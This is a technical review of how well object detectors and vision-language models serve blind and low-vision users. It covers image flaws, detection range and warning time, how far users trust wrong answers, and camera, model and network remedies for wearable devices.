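Garg and colleagues could say little about darkness because only four photographs in their collection had at least four votes for "too dark", so they left lighting out of the regression. Dark photographs are uncommon in VizWiz, and two in five of them are unrecognizable, so removing unrecognizable pictures removes many of the dark ones.

In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP, the image-and-text model that underlies several open-vocabulary detectors. CLIP's accuracy at naming objects was 15 percentage points lower on photographs by blind and low-vision people than on photographs from the web. Part of this gap comes from differences in the objects photographed, so the researchers also estimated the effect of each image flaw within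 a labelled part of VizWiz and within ORBIT, a set of phone videos that 67 blind and low-vision people took of their own belongings.

| Flaw | Change in accuracy, ORBIT | Change in accuracy, VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Bad lighting | −23 points | −8 points |
| Blur | −11 points | −1 point |
| Obstruction | −9 points | −14 points |
| Rotation | −9 points | −8 points |

Lighting did the most harm in ORBIT. Blur hardly mattered in VizWiz but was the worst flaw in Garg and colleagues' test on photographs from the same source, probably because the tasks differed. CLIP only had to choose a general category from a list, and a mug's shape is still recognizable when small print is too blurred to read. Blur is therefore likely to matter less for a device that only has to notice a bench than it did in Garg and colleagues' test.

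Bad framing lowered accuracy in VizWiz but raised it in ORBIT, where people started each video with the phone close to the object and then moved back. The first frames cut off part of the object but showed the rest large. At least for CLIP, being close to the object improved accuracy more than having all of it in view.

Massiceti and colleagues state that the effects of several flaws add up, but their regression had no terms for combinations of flaws, so they assumed this rather than testing it. Garg and colleagues' results are better evidence on whether the effects add up.

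CLIP also had trouble with objects that rarely appear on the web. In the ORBIT videos that show one object alone, it recognized 58.9% of everyday objects but only 41.8% of those that assist blind people, such as guide canes and Braille devices. In cluttered scenes, the figures were 50.9% and 25.8%. Glasses that use CLIP would therefore tend to be worse at finding a cane the user has put down than at finding everyday objects.

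### From naming an object to locating it

Naming a product that fills the picture is a different task from object detection, which also requires locating the object. None of Garg and colleagues' models had to draw a box around a product, and a model can often name a product by reading its label without locating it. A device that guides a hand to a bottle or warns of an obstacle also needs the object's position.

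Massiceti and colleagues tested the open-vocabulary detector OWL-ViT on 180 images from ORBIT, nine for each of 20 objects. Its highest-confidence box was correct in all nine images for 6 of the 10 everyday objects, but for only 3 of the 10 assistive objects. These results do not indicate average performance, because the researchers had picked the objects on which CLIP performed best and worst.

Correct boxes had an average confidence of 0.084 for everyday objects and 0.016 for assistive ones, while wrong boxes averaged 0.008 for both. A device with a fixed confidence threshold of 0.05 would therefore discard most correct detections of assistive objects if their scores are close to the average.

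*VizWiz-FewShot* (Tseng, Bell and Gurari, 2022) is a much larger test. Crowdworkers outlined 9,861 objects of 100 kinds in 4,622 VizWiz photographs. The researchers then tested few-shot detectors, which learn a new kind of object from a handful of labelled examples. Such detectors would suit blind users, who photograph a huge variety of things, but learning to detect an object from a few examples is much harder than learning from thousands.

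Both detectors scored very low. DeFRCN, the better one, reached a strict mAP of 12.6 with ten examples per class and 4.0 with one. YOLACT reached 6.6 with ten.

Much of this is due to the few-shot task, so the scores don't show how badly an ordinary detector would do on blind people's photographs. In a second, more informative experiment, Tseng and colleagues trained DeFRCN on COCO, gave it ten COCO examples of each of 20 further classes, and tested it on those classes in both collections. It scored 16.7 on COCO and 4.6 on VizWiz, little more than a quarter as much.

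Flawed images may not be the main cause of that loss. The researchers called a photograph high quality if none of the five crowdworkers had found it unrecognizable, and medium quality if one or two had. The table shows strict mAP for both groups and for three sizes of object:

| Photographs or objects | DeFRCN, 5 examples | DeFRCN, 10 examples | YOLACT, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 10.3 | 13.6 | 6.7 |
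| Medium quality | 10.7 | 12.8 | 6.2 |
| Small objects | 6.8 | 12.2 | 4.4 |
| Medium-sized objects | 17.0 | 18.2 | 6.4 |
| Large objects | 8.9 | 11.5 | 7.3 |

Image quality made almost no difference to detection accuracy. Blur and bad framing may still reduce accuracy, because the two groups don't separate photographs by type of flaw and leave out the worst ones. Also, if a detector already fails on most good photographs, poor image quality can't lower its accuracy much further.

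YOLACT tended to do worst on small objects, as Tseng and colleagues conclude. They conclude the same about DeFRCN, but with ten examples it did slightly worse on large objects than on small ones, and best on medium-sized ones.

"Small" here covers objects up to the area of a square of 350 × 350 pixels, far above the size at which COCO calls an object large. Blind users hold the phone close to what they are asking about, and the average object takes up about six times as much of the picture as in COCO. Training on smaller objects may explain both DeFRCN's trouble with the largest ones and the close-range misses in the New York backpack videos. Tseng and colleagues suspect that DeFRCN also struggles because large objects often have something in front of them, such as food on a plate.

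The objects also tend to be left of centre. Half have their centre in the leftmost 39% of the picture, perhaps because many people hold the item in the left hand and the phone in the right. Photographs on the web usually have the subject in the middle, so a detector trained on them may be biased towards objects there.

### From a phone in the hand to a camera on the head

Blind people took the VizWiz photographs because they needed an answer, a condition researchers can't reproduce by degrading clean photographs. But they were usually standing or sitting still with the object within reach. A cereal box 20 cm wide is 480 pixels wide when it is 40 cm from a 1080p camera with a 90-degree view. A person appears that wide from about 1 m away. The photographs therefore can't be used to measure how accuracy falls with distance, and their blur probably comes more from shaky hands and poor close focus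 than from walking or turning the head.

Most of the pictures also come from old phones, because the app gathered its questions in the four years after May 2011. A current phone should produce less blur and noise, but the user still has to aim it. The pictures have also been public for years, so the newer models may have trained on some of them, which would inflate their scores.

The results apply most directly to glasses that answer questions, since many people already use them to identify products. The wearer has to hold the product in the camera's view, again without seeing the picture. The results apply much less to a device that warns of obstacles, which does not need to read small print but has to detect things the wearer never chose to photograph.

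## Studies of blind users: errors, warning time and reliance

The consequences of an error depend on the wearer's task and on whether the detector missed an object or reported one that wasn't there. A wearer looking for an empty chair loses a few seconds if the detector misses it, but may be injured if it misses an approaching scooter.

| Task | Usual distance | If the device misses the object | If the device is wrong |
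|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object | Across a room or hall | The wearer keeps searching, or decides it isn't there | They walk to the wrong place |
| Identifying an object in the hand | 20 to 50 cm | They take another picture | They may eat or take the wrong thing |
| Avoiding a collision | 2 m to well over 10 m | They may walk into it, or it may hit them | They stop for nothing, and may start to ignore warnings |

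No single confidence threshold suits all three. The threshold should be high for identifying a medicine bottle, because "I don't know" is a much better answer than the wrong name. Collision warnings need a low threshold, but false alarms then add up quickly. At 30 frames a second, a detector that draws one false box per 1,000 frames would interrupt the wearer almost twice a minute.

### How much warning a detection gives

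The warning time is the detection range divided by the closing speed, the speed at which the gap shrinks. For someone walking at 1.3 m/s, the closing speed is 1.3 m/s for a fixed obstacle and 6.8 m/s for a scooter coming towards them at 5.5 m/s (20 km/h).

The table uses the detection ranges of 6 and 12 m from the New York backpack study and an assumed time of one second for a short spoken warning. The last column is for a device that waits for a VLM. In *ObjectFinder*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4 took 3.5 s to reply to their experimental glasses.

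| Hazard and range | Total time | Left after 0.1 s of processing and the warning | Left after a 3.5 s reply and the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacle, 6 m | 4.6 s | 3.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Fixed obstacle, 12 m | 9.2 s | 8.1 s | 4.7 s |
| Scooter, 6 m | 0.9 s | None | None |
| Scooter, 12 m | 1.8 s | 0.7 s | None |

For fixed obstacles, even the shorter range leaves plenty of time if the device uses a fast detector. For the scooter, a 6 m range is too short for a spoken warning, because the scooter arrives before the warning ends. If the wearer also needs a second to react, a spoken warning requires a range of about 14 m. A vibration that takes 0.2 s to feel would reduce this to about 9 m.

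These times are optimistic. The ranges are for standing people in nearly full view, and even then the detector can miss one person in ten. A 12 cm kerb may look too small to detect until it is 1.3 m away, which leaves one second in total. A scooter can also come from the side or from behind, outside the camera's view. Yuan and colleagues propose four cameras on the backpack partly for this reason.

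A white cane reaches about a metre ahead, which gives 0.8 s of warning at the same walking speed. But the user feels the obstacle directly, without waiting for processing or speech. The cane also helps with hazards beyond its reach. Hersh notes that it shows other people that its user is blind, so they take more care not to bump into the user. A scooter rider who sees the cane may steer away before any camera could give a useful warning.

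### Where the 100 ms target comes from

The VIS4ION team wants the backpack to report an object within 100 ms of it appearing. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally agreed limit on this delay for pedestrians. They chose 100 ms because a large, fast eye movement takes up to about that long, and a sighted pedestrian would use such a movement to look at a possible hazard.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the 100 ms target to their previous work, but the reference is to a textbook on the neurology of eye movements. Two years later, Azzino and colleagues repeated the target and cited Yuan and colleagues' analysis for it. Neither paper tested whether blind pedestrians avoid more collisions with a delay of 100 ms than with a longer one. The target is therefore based on an analogy with sighted people, and the analogy is loose because an eye movement is only the start of noticing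 a hazard.

The choice of target matters because it determines which equipment looks good enough. Yuan and colleagues simulated a walk through Manhattan with three ways of running the detector:

| Where the detector runs | Range | Typical delay | Delay within 100 ms | Delay within 150 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the backpack, smallest video | 6 m | 108 ms | Never | Always |
| On a server, over 4G, 1080P | 12 m | 106 ms | Never | 95% of the time |
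| On a server, over fast 5G with 4G as a backup, 1080P | 12 m | 84 ms | 75% of the time | 97% of the time |

With a limit of 100 ms, only 5G is acceptable. With 150 ms, 4G is almost as good. In the extra 50 ms, the scooter gets 34 cm closer and the walker moves less than 7 cm, so it is hard to see why a designer should reject 4G for this reason. (The delays leave out the time needed to speak or vibrate, which would put every option over 100 ms.)

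Range matters far more than small differences in delay. The backpack could process 1080P video itself, with a delay of 211 ms. The scooter would still be 10.6 m away when the result was ready, compared with 5.3 m for the smallest video. The processor can handle fewer than six 1080P frames a second, so if the scooter appeared just after it had started on a frame, the scooter would come another 1.2 m closer before the next one. The warning would still come much earlier than with the smallest video. But the larger frames would take more computing power, and the battery already lasts only two to three hours when the detector runs continuously.

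### When a wider view slows the search

To find something, the user has to point the camera at it and keep it in view while approaching. Manduchi and Coughlan (2014), in *The Last Meter*, tested how the width of the camera's view and its frame rate affect this task. Their 18 blind participants, aged 18 to 71, used an iPhone 4 to search for coloured discs, 16 cm wide, on a wall. None of them could see the discs.

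The researchers chose discs that the software could detect almost perfectly, so that nearly all the difficulty came from aiming. The phone was silent when no target was in view. Otherwise, it gave instructions such as "turn left" and beeped when the target was near the centre of the picture. Participants started 1.5 m from the wall and had to bring the phone to within about 30 cm of the right disc, with the whole disc in view.

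Each participant did ten scored trials with each of four settings. The phone used either its normal lens, with a view of about 48 by 61 degrees, or a clip-on fisheye lens, with a view of 87 by 130 degrees. It processed either several frames a second or one every two seconds.

The fisheye lens kept the target in view more of the time, as expected. At the slow frame rate, it also cut the average time for the full task from 64 to 30 s. But it makes a target look smaller, so an app that needs a certain number of pixels, for example to read a sign, needs the user to come closer. Manduchi and Coughlan therefore reanalysed the recordings as if the task had ended at other distances, always counting the last 70 cm of the approach:

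| What the user needs | Stopping distance, normal lens | Stopping distance, fisheye | Time, normal lens | Time, fisheye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get within reach | 57 cm | 57 cm | 23.1 s | 13.6 s |
| The same pixels on the target | 57 cm | 30 cm | 14.8 s | 20.7 s |
| The same pixels, with the target centred | 57 cm | 30 cm | 16.3 s | 23.1 s |

The times in the first row are averages over both frame rates, and the times in the other two rows are for the fast rate only. The two lenses did not differ significantly when participants had to get within reach of the target and also point the phone at it accurately.

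The fisheye was slower in the last two rows because its users had to finish closer to the wall, where a small hand movement puts the target out of view. No participant did these shorter tasks, and people who knew they could stop at 57 cm might have moved differently. Still, the result is consistent with the optics. A wide view suits reaching for a door handle, but a narrow view is better for having the sign beside it read aloud.

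The slow frame rate added 9 to 13 s in most versions of the task. Users had often turned too far by the time the phone finished saying "turn left", and some swung the phone back and forth past the target. A VLM that takes 3.5 s to reply would probably cause the same problem if it had to guide someone's aim.

One participant said, "When I don't hear anything, I feel I am lost." In this experiment, silence almost always meant that the camera was pointing the wrong way. With an ordinary detector, it could also mean that the detector had missed a target in view or that there was no target in the room, and the user would need to respond differently in each case.

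### Searching a room with glasses

Liu and colleagues' glasses combine a detector with a VLM. The wearer says "Find the teapot", then turns their head to scan the room while the open-vocabulary detector YOLO-World searches each frame. When it finds a teapot, the glasses play a tone to signal the wearer to stop and announce the teapot's distance and clock direction. The wearer can then ask GPT-4 for a route or a description of what is nearby.

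Eight blind people wore the glasses to search for six objects in a small office and six in a living room. They used the full system in one room and, in the other, a simpler version that could detect only a fixed list of object classes. They succeeded in 47 of 48 searches with the full system and 43 of 48 with the simpler one. The comparison favours the full system, because the simpler detector had no class for two of the six objects in each room. Searches that involved a route took 71 s on average with the full system and 79 s with the simpler one, but the times varied widely.

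The full system detected every target. This is weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere, because Liu and colleagues had set its confidence threshold by testing the same objects in the same two rooms until there were no false alarms. The rooms were also quiet and well controlled. In a new scene, the system first needed almost two minutes to prepare the detector.

One participant using the simpler version concluded that a pair of headphones wasn't there, and stopped looking, because the descriptions hadn't mentioned them. The full system can mislead users in a similar way, since it treats any object it hasn't found within 45 s as absent. Someone looking for lost keys would then stop searching the room the keys are in.

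Participants could find the target and still miss an obstacle on the way to it. In the living room, a low coffee table stood on the way to the sofa, and four of the eight participants mentioned the risk of overlooking it. One said that if they hadn't already known about the table, "I would have just run into it". The camera sat at eye level and had a limited vertical view, and participants weren't used to lowering their heads to look for furniture.

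A second camera lower down could help. *Beyond Physical Reach* (2025) compared head-mounted and cane-mounted cameras for finding a building's entrance. The head camera located the user more accurately, and the cane camera covered more of the ground. Using both worked better than using either alone.

The glasses could also make a low obstacle sound farther away than it was, because they measured distance from the wearer's head. For a table 40 cm high and one metre ahead, a camera 1.6 m above the floor would measure a distance of almost 1.6 m. As they approached an object, participants noticed that the distances seemed too large.

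The VLM's route advice was less reliable than the detector. After the study, two people checked 62 sets of directions against the pictures and judged that about 23% risked a collision. When Liu and colleagues gave the same pictures to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share fell to 12% for each. Both models date from 2025 and current ones may do better, but no model can steer someone around a table below the edge of the picture.

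The participants walked without canes, so the study tested the glasses as a replacement for the cane. A sighted volunteer walked beside them for safety. Someone using a cane would probably have found the coffee table with the tip, and might have needed less route advice.

### The errors people notice and the ones they accept

A user who is holding an object can check the device's answer against the object's weight, shape and sound. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, tested how well this works. They sent 15 grocery items and an iPhone 8 to the homes of 12 people, aged 32 to 70. Three were totally blind, five could perceive light and four were legally blind with some useful sight.

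The participants knew which 15 products were in the set. They picked one at random, photographed it and listened to the name the app gave. If the app's confidence was too low, it said "Don't know" and they took another picture. Once they heard a name, they judged whether it was right and how certain they were. Each person went through all the products twice.

The app was right about 76% of the time. These are the average results per person, for the 29.5 trials with a recorded judgement:

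| | Participant accepted the name | Participant rejected the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name was correct | 21.8 | 0.8 |
| Name was wrong | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Participants noticed only about half of the errors. Their checks still helped somewhat, lowering the share of wrong names from 23% overall to 14% among the names they accepted. They seldom rejected a correct name, so their main problem was trusting the names too much.

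Participants were certain or very certain in 84% of the trials in which they accepted a wrong name, almost as often as when they accepted a correct one (90%). Most of them also said afterwards that errors weren't hard to identify.

Participants caught errors most easily when the product felt different from the one the app named. Diced tomatoes and chicken broth, for example, move differently when shaken. But a can of Coca-Cola feels just like a can of Diet Coke, and the difference might matter a lot to a person with diabetes. One participant noticed a mistake only when the app gave the same name to two cans of sparkling water that should have been different flavours.

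Participants didn't get better at noticing errors during the session. They noticed 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They decided faster in the second round, in 4.2 s instead of 6.8 s, but were less certain, partly because the app sometimes gave the same product a different name. A few weeks of use might teach people more about which products an app confuses.

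A "don't know" result worked better than a wrong name because it prompted people to act. In 119 of 216 cases, they turned the product to show another side. They also moved the camera (29 cases), moved the product to another place (23) or changed how they held it (17). They tried again without changing anything in only 10 cases. Most knew little about how machine learning works, but these changes were sensible ways to give a recognizer a better view. They often needed several attempts because the app couldn't report what was wrong with the picture.

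People may check an app's output less in everyday life than they did in an experiment about errors. When Hong and Kacorri asked participants about the apps they already used, in 9 of 20 cases they said they never verified the output. One said, "If it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it." Garg and colleagues' survey found similar habits.

This recognizer used a network from 2015, and today's models would make fewer mistakes with 15 common groceries. That would reduce the harm, but the remaining errors might be harder to notice because people would have less reason to doubt an answer.

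### Keeping the cane and trusting the device

The best argument for an imperfect detector is that it adds to what the wearer already has. A cane can't find a branch at head height, so a detector that detects three out of four such branches still prevents some injuries. Ultrasonic sensors are an alternative to a camera for this job, and they work as well in the dark as in daylight. Hersh describes spectacles that use them to detect overhanging obstacles up to 6 m away.

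This argument assumes that the wearer stays as careful as before. As an invented example, suppose that someone using a cane and listening would miss 10 out of 100 hazards. Adding a device that detects 75% of hazards, and is no more likely to miss the ones the wearer misses, would reduce the number missed to 2.5. If the wearer stopped using the cane and listening, and relied on the device alone, the number missed would rise to 25.

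After a device has worked well for a month, users may walk a little faster or listen less closely to traffic. This is a more likely danger than giving up the cane altogether, which few people would do. Liu and colleagues' study could not measure these changes because participants did not use canes, and Hong and Kacorri's could not because it took place at a table.

Some evidence suggests that people are more cautious about devices for walking than about apps that name products. Hersh cites an earlier review of wearable obstacle detectors, which found that users weren't confident in the reliability of any of them. Most of the blind participants in Lee and colleagues' corridor test were also slow to rely on the device's announcements. This caution protects people from false alarms, but it also uses up warning time and can't help when the device gives no warning.

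Misses are therefore harder to guard against than wrong identifications. A user can compare a wrong product name with the object in their hand, but has nothing to check when the device misses a branch. If the device has been right all week, its silence will seem to mean that the path is clear.

Meta's general warning not to rely on its glasses' descriptions may protect the company, but a wearer can't tell from it which descriptions are wrong or when the picture is too poor to use. Liu and colleagues suggest that devices word each answer to reflect how reliable it is, and that designers work out with blind users when users should fall back on the cane. They haven't yet tested whether either measure would make people rely less on a device when it is likely to fail.

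## Trials of remedies in the camera, the model and the network

A wearer can't tell a missed obstacle from a clear path, so designers should aim mainly to reduce misses. Larger images, better training, sharper frames and extra sensors can help, but each uses processing time, battery power or money, and some make detection worse in certain conditions.

### Larger images on newer hardware

In the New York backpack study, going from the smallest video to 1080P doubled the detection range from 6 to 12 m. The larger frames also took longer to process. Yuan and colleagues timed their small YOLOv5 model on the backpack's own computer, a Jetson Xavier NX running at 15 watts, and on a server:

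| Video size | Billion operations per frame | Time on the backpack | Time on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 672 × 378 | 5.4 | 75 ms | 5.1 ms |
| 720P | 19.6 | 96 ms | 10.4 ms |
| 1080P | 43.4 | 178 ms | 18.7 ms |
| 2.2K | 57.2 | 232 ms | 23.4 ms |

A 1080P frame needs eight times as much computation as the smallest one but took only 2.4 times as long on the backpack. Much of the 75 ms was therefore probably overhead that doesn't depend on image size.

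Small computers have become much faster since then. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), a study of fruit detection, ran YOLO26s on a Jetson Orin Nano Super. With a 640 × 640 input, the computer took 7 to 8 ms to turn an image in memory into a list of detections. A 1080p frame has about five times as many pixels, so it might take roughly 40 ms, less than a quarter of the backpack's time.

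Other timings are less encouraging. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports 31 ms for YOLOv10n, a smaller model, on the ordinary Orin Nano. At that rate, a 1080P frame would take about 160 ms. The Super is a faster version of the board, but software probably explains part of such a large gap. In *Benchmarking Edge Inference Strategies for Deep Learning Models in Industrial Machine Vision* (2026), a YOLOv8 model took 20.8 ms with PyTorch, the usual research software, and 10.6 ms on the same chip with TensorRT, which compiles a model for a particular chip.

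Published timings also tend to leave out work that a real device has to do. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) reports that a YOLO model took 47.8 ms per image on an old Jetson Nano. The total was 101.4 ms when the timing included decoding the image, preparing it and passing it between programs.

Power limits devices worn on the face more than speed does. The Orin Nano drew 11.4 watts while running LAF-YOLOv10, a version of YOLOv10n with an extra grid of 4-pixel cells for small objects. At that rate, the backpack's 66 watt-hour battery would last less than six hours, even if it powered nothing else. Glasses with an assumed battery of 1 watt-hour would last about five minutes. Glasses that need a large image processed continuously will have to send it to a phone, a belt pack or a server.

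### Searching the frame in tiles

Tiled detection cuts a frame into overlapping pieces, runs the detector on each piece at full resolution and merges the boxes. This preserves every pixel of a distant person without giving the detector an image larger than those it was trained on.

Covering a 1080P frame takes eight tiles of 640 × 640 pixels if the tiles overlap by at least 30%. The detector also needs one pass over the whole frame, shrunk to 640 pixels, to find people too close to fit in a tile. That makes nine passes, while a single pass over the frame at full resolution takes about as much computation as five 640-pixel passes.

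Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, tested whether tiles are worth this. They point out that earlier studies usually compared tiling with a whole image at low resolution, so some of the reported gain came simply from using more pixels. Their own comparison used drone photographs about 1,360 pixels wide. These are the results for YOLOv10s:

| Method | Strict AP |
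|---|---|
| Whole image at 1,280 pixels | 33.7 |
| Standard tiling | 31.5 |
| Whole image at 1,280 pixels, plus tiles | 35.0 |
| Whole image at 2,048 pixels | 38.5 |
| Whole image at 2,048 pixels, plus tiles with improved merging | 40.7 |

Every detector that the researchers could train at 2,048 pixels did better with one larger, untiled image than with tiles and ordinary merging.

The main weakness of tiling is in merging the tiles' results. If a tile's edge cuts through a person, one tile may produce a box around half of them and its neighbour a box around all of them. When the two boxes overlap too little, the software keeps both and counts an extra person. The improved method gives less weight to predictions near a tile's edge and combines the tiles' raw outputs before selecting any boxes. It scored 1.2 points higher than a single pass at 2,560 pixels but needed 2.8 times as much computing.

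Tiles clearly helped only on satellite images several thousand pixels wide, where they added 4.3 to 5.6 points of lenient mAP with the improved merging. Frames from a wearable are much closer in size to the drone photographs, so a maker should first try a detector trained on full-size frames. A larger image was also a better use of computing than a larger model. YOLO26s at 2,048 pixels scored a point higher than the larger YOLO26m at 1,280 pixels, with 20% less computing.

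A wearable could still use tiles with less computation by searching only the part of the frame where distant objects appear. If a 1080P camera with a 90-degree view is level and 1.6 m above flat ground, the feet of a person 10 m away appear about 150 pixels below the horizon, and their head appears close to it. One row of four tiles would cover everyone farther away, even if the wearer's head tilted by several degrees. This would fail on a steep hill or a staircase.

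### Sending frames to a server

A server can run a larger model and spares the wearer's battery, but sending each frame and returning the result takes time. For 1080P video over fast 5G, Yuan and colleagues estimate a total delay of 84 ms, made up of 33 ms for the gap between frames, 17 ms for compression, 19 ms for detection and 15 ms for the network. Over 4G, the network takes 37 ms and the total is 106 ms.

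Newer hardware weakens the case for a server. If a small board can process a 1080P frame in 40 ms, it would take 73 ms including the gap between frames, and it would work without a signal. At the slower of the published timings, the board would take over 190 ms, and the server would be much faster.

The network figures come from a simulated walk through Manhattan that used planned sites for 5G antennas and detailed 3D models of the buildings. The wearer got a quarter of the available bandwidth. The 4G connection never carried more than about 36 Mbps, but it exceeded 20 Mbps more than 90% of the time. Fast 5G reached 120 Mbps, enough for four cameras, at least 40% of the time, but buildings easily block its signal. Near Herald Square, the wearer walked for about a minute and a half without a clear line to either antenna.

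Sending video from all four cameras within the 100 ms limit worked 65% of the time. Giving only the front camera full quality raised this to 72%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the simulation assumed the encoder could match every change in the connection exactly.

Azzino and colleagues later built the adaptive part and tested it on real 5G equipment. They streamed their one-minute recording of a walk and changed the available bandwidth about every ten seconds. The server estimated the connection's speed from the arriving data, and the device used this estimate to choose the bit rate and resolution of the next frames. Without this adjustment, a device sends more than a weak connection can carry, so frames queue up and arrive late.

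With adaptation, the network and detection together took less than 100 ms throughout. A fixed 20 Mbps stream took longer than that 40% of the time. The average network delay was about 40 ms with adaptation and 80 ms without. However, the 100 ms doesn't include the gap between frames or the time for compression, which Yuan and colleagues put at 50 ms. Adding those would bring the adaptive system's average to about 110 ms. The phone also stayed in one place during the test, so no buildings or passing people blocked the signal.

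When the connection weakens, the system lowers the resolution and keeps sending 30 frames a second. It can still reliably detect people nearby, but not those far away. In the smallest of Yuan and colleagues' video sizes, a person 3 m away is 190 pixels tall, while one 15 m away is only 38, well below the 100 or so pixels that the backpack's detector needed.

Small hazards don't get this protection. A 12 cm kerb 2 m away is 58 pixels tall in 1080P but only 20 in the smallest video. A device that lowers its resolution may therefore stop detecting nearby kerbs even though it still finds people, so it should tell the wearer when it does this. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the backpack process 720P video itself if the connection gets very weak.

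### Training on poor images

A detector trained on blurred, dark or foggy images should cope better with them, but it may forget other things. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak and colleagues tried to limit this forgetting in the open-vocabulary detector GLIP-T. They froze all its original parameters and added a small trainable grid of numbers to each layer of the backbone, plus a block that lets the layers exchange information.

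This version was trained on BDD-100K, a large collection of driving images in varied weather, and compared with retraining the whole model. None of the versions had trained on DAWN, which contains driving images in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms.

| Training | Parameters trained | BDD-100K | DAWN | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.4 | 33.8 | 46.6 |
| Added grids only | 1.6 million | 45.1 | 32.5 | 43.2 |
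| Added grids and exchange block | 2.4 million | 55.2 | 36.1 | 33.4 |
| Whole model | 232 million | 66.4 | 36.0 | 3.0 |

(The BDD-100K scores use the lenient measure.)

Much of the gain of almost 24 points on BDD-100K probably comes from learning what driving images and their labels look like. On DAWN, a better test of robustness to bad weather, the same training added only 2.3 points.

The last column shows how well each model still finds everyday objects, which matters if one device is to do several tasks. Retraining the whole model almost eliminated this ability, and the lighter method reduced it by 13 points. That loss may be acceptable in a device that only warns of street hazards, but not in glasses also used to find keys and teapots. Because the lighter method leaves the original parameters unchanged, the software should be able to switch the additions on for walking and off for searching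 a room.

Training on clean images can also make a detector worse in the dark. *DarkDriving* tested YOLOv11 on cars at night. The standard version had a lenient AP of 0.316, and further training on daytime images from the same test track cut this to 0.166. A maker who trains a detector further on sunny street photographs should therefore check that it hasn't got worse at night.

The damage in the training images also has to match the damage the camera produces. Hao and colleagues gained only about one point by training RA-YOLO on compressed images.

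### Repairing the image before detection

Brightening software can make a night photograph look almost like a daytime one, so it seems an obvious aid to detection. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cascaded Instability*, tested this with YOLOv8 on photographs that they had darkened artificially and on ExDark, a collection of real dark photographs. Scores are lenient mAP:

| Method | Artificially darkened | Real dark photographs |
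|---|---|---|
| No brightening | 63.4 | 50.0 |
| LLFormer, then detection | 66.2 | 46.6 |
| Retinexformer, then detection | 67.8 | 47.6 |
| Retinexformer trained together with the detector | 68.6 | 49.5 |
| LR-YOLO (no separate brightening) | 71.7 | 54.5 |

Brightening improved detection on artificially darkened photographs but worsened it on real dark ones. This is probably because the researchers darkened the photographs by lowering pixel values along a simple curve, without adding noise, and a brightening network can learn to reverse that curve. In a real dark photograph, the network amplifies the noise along with the signal.

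Detectors are also unusually sensitive to small changes in an image. Zhao and colleagues measured how much a tiny change in the input alters a network's output, and found that the effect was nearly ten times as large in the detector as in the restoration network. Traces of image processing too faint for people to notice can therefore make a detection appear or vanish.

Their own method, LR-YOLO, trains the detector on degraded images and gives it a second task, reconstructing the clean image from its early layers, which encourages those layers to preserve detail. Part of the gain seems to come just from training on dark images, because the same detector scored 51.6 on ExDark without the method's two additions.

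An average score can hide worse detection of distant objects. On COCO photographs that Zhao and colleagues had darkened, a general restoration network called InstructIR raised YOLOv8's score for large objects from 45.1 to 46.5 but lowered its score for small ones from 16.5 to 15.0. A wearer might therefore get slightly better warnings of a person nearby but worse warnings of a person down the street.

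*DarkDriving* similarly found that, on real night images, five of six brightening methods lowered the standard detector's AP. Retinexformer made the pictures much more like their daytime versions, raising the peak signal-to-noise ratio from 6.6 to 23.7 decibels, yet it cut AP from 0.316 to 0.173. The sixth method, SNR-Aware, raised AP to 0.363. *A review of advancements in low-light image enhancement using deep learning* (2025) also notes that the methods with the best image-quality scores don't do well in detection.

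Brightening works in some settings. *Bridge Damage Detection from Low-Light UAV Imagery via Degradation-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Enhancement* (2026) reports that brightening raised YOLOv8m's lenient mAP from 0.28 to between 0.39 and 0.48, depending on the method. The best result recovered about half of what the detector had lost to poor light. A device maker can't know in advance whether brightening will help, so the only safe course is to test the chosen method with the chosen detector on real night frames from the device.

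The results for blur are more promising. *UAV Video Deblurring via Motion-Aware Diffusion* (Hu, Huang and Ishikawa, 2026) compared five ways of sharpening artificially blurred drone videos before detection. The detector's strict AP was 21.5 on the blurred video and between 29.2 and 35.1 after sharpening. The paper's own method worked best. It aligns earlier frames with the current one, ignores the parts that don't match and uses the rest to fill in lost detail. Using eight earlier frames instead of one raised AP from 31.0 to 35.1.

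It added about 40 ms per frame to the detection time, and would probably take longer on a wearable's processor. According to *SSMB* (2026), a paper on finding distinctive points in blurred images, deblurring networks introduce false detail when blur is severe and are too slow for live use. A quick turn of the head produces severe blur.

Training the detector to handle blur may work as well as sharpening the images, without the extra step. On photographs that Zhao and colleagues blurred artificially, YOLOv8 scored 50.8. Its score rose to 80.1 when a restoration network sharpened the images first, and to 82.3 with their training method. Both studies used simulated blur and networks trained on similar blur, so gains on a worn camera would probably be smaller.

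### Getting a better frame in the first place

No software can fully recover detail that the camera never recorded, so it makes sense to start with the exposure. *SelfHVD* (2025) describes phone videos that people filmed with a 16 ms exposure while walking through shopping streets, car parks and subway stations. An average head turn peaks at 104 degrees a second. At that speed, a head-worn camera with the same exposure would rotate 1.7 degrees while recording one frame, which is more than half the width of a person 10 m away (2.9 degrees).

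Shortening the exposure to about 4 ms (1/240 s) would reduce the blur to a quarter. The camera would then have to amplify the signal fourfold, or by 12 decibels, to keep the same brightness. The tests on car cameras found no significant loss of precision even at 30 decibels, so capping the exposure while the wearer is moving looks like an easy improvement in moderately dim light. It would fail on an unlit path, because noise would hide most of the scene.

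Combining frames can recover some of the lost light. Four exposures of 1/240 s collect as much light as one of 1/60 s, and software can line them up before adding them, so the camera's movement causes less blur. Anything that moves between the frames, such as a cyclist, may leave a ghost image unless the software detects the mismatch.

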